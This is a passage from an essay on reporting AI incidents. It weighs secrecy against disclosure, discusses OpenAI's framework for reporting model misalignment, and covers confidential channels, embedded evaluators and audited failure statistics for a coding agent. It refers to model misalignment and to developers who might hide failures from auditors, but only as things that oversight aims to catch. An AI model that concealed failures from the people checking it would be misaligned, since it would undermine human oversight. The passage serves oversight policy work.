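There are legitimate reasons for secrecy besides protecting customers' privacy. Publishing a security flaw before its owner has fixed it helps attackers. Wei and Heim point out that people stop making voluntary reports if they expect a fine. They distinguish reporting systems meant for learning from those meant to hold companies responsible, and observe that few do both because the two aims require opposite designs. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require investigations of near misses under a no-blame principle.

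The reasons to disclose outweigh the reasons to keep quiet when somebody outside the company is at risk. Services Australia could not close the hole in its portal until it knew about it, and a malicious attacker might have used it in the meantime. Other developers also need to learn what can go wrong, as Anthropic did from OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. When a company alone decides what to release, outsiders can't infer from a short list of incidents that few occurred.

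The two cases conflict less when it is clear who would receive what information. The risk of helping attackers is a reason to withhold a vulnerability's technical details from the public until it is repaired, but not to hide its existence from the system's owner. Privacy is a reason not to publish transcripts, but the number of sessions and failures usually reveals nothing about individuals. The fear of liability is harder to accommodate. Promising confidentiality can encourage engineers to report near misses, but extending that promise to serious harm would leave victims without the facts they need to claim compensation.

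OpenAI's voluntary rules, published on 16 September as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, let the hardest cases wait, which can make early reports unrepresentative. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify somebody outside the company, have no fixed deadline. The first six reports did not appear to mention the Medicare breach, according to Tom's Hardware, although OpenAI had known about it for over a month. Cases published in the early months are therefore likely to be simpler and less harmful than those still under investigation.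 OpenAI also warns that the reports don't show how often misalignment occurs.

### Remedies for withheld records

Confidential reporting would mainly help with failures that staff or users notice but keep to themselves. Wei and Heim classify reporting systems as open, confidential or anonymous, depending on who may know the reporter's identity. A system can also have separate channels for different groups. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others. A coding-agent developer could set up separate channels for its engineers, support staff and customers' administrators.

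Anonymous reports are harder to use because, without a name or session number, the team may be unable to match them to logs, remove duplicates or use them for capture-recapture. A confidential system, in which a trusted recipient can go back to the reporter with questions, loses less information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have a similar private agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute could not establish how they use the agreement, and outsiders cannot tell what it has prevented.

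Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its records. They are best suited to finding failures that the company has logged but not recognised or not disclosed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such evaluators in September 2026, and Anthropic committed to having them. The Hugging Face investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. To judge completeness, an evaluator needs the right to choose the sample and enough computing power to search it. Few independent organisations could pay for a review that costs $500,000 a day.

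Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping records for investigators to request, which is a more limited form of access. It works once somebody knows an incident has happened, but it does less for unrecognised failures, because nobody requests the records of a session that seems to have gone well. Georgetown's CSET proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting with an independent agency to investigate incidents. Citizens could then report harm the developer never saw, and the agency could look for facts missing from the first report. The agency would need legal powers to obtain logs and to learn whether logs had existed.

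Audited summary statistics would give the public a failure rate without revealing anyone's conversations. The developer would publish a small set of totals, and an auditor with access to the logs would check them. For the coding agent, these totals could be the 2,000,000 sessions, the 1,600,000 with readable logs, the 4,800 that the detector flagged, the 1,604 failures that reviewers confirmed, the 300 that users reported and the 120 on both lists. From these figures alone, a customer could calculate the worst-case bounds, repeat the capture-recapture estimate and ask why the detector caught only 40% of the failures users had reported.

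The auditor would have to check more than the arithmetic, because a developer could lower its figures by narrowing the definition of a failure, counting trivial sessions in the exposure or closing a complaints channel. The auditor should therefore draw a random sample of logs, apply the published definition and compare the result with the developer's. It should also compare the total number of sessions with billing records, since a developer that deleted its worst sessions would have logs for fewer sessions than it charged for. Small totals may still identify a customer, especially when only one bank uses the agent for a certain task, so some categories would have to be merged.

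An auditor can confirm that 400,000 sessions are missing and find out which customers they came from, but cannot recover logs that never existed. The range from 0.1% to 20% therefore narrows only if the developer can justify an assumption about the missing sessions.
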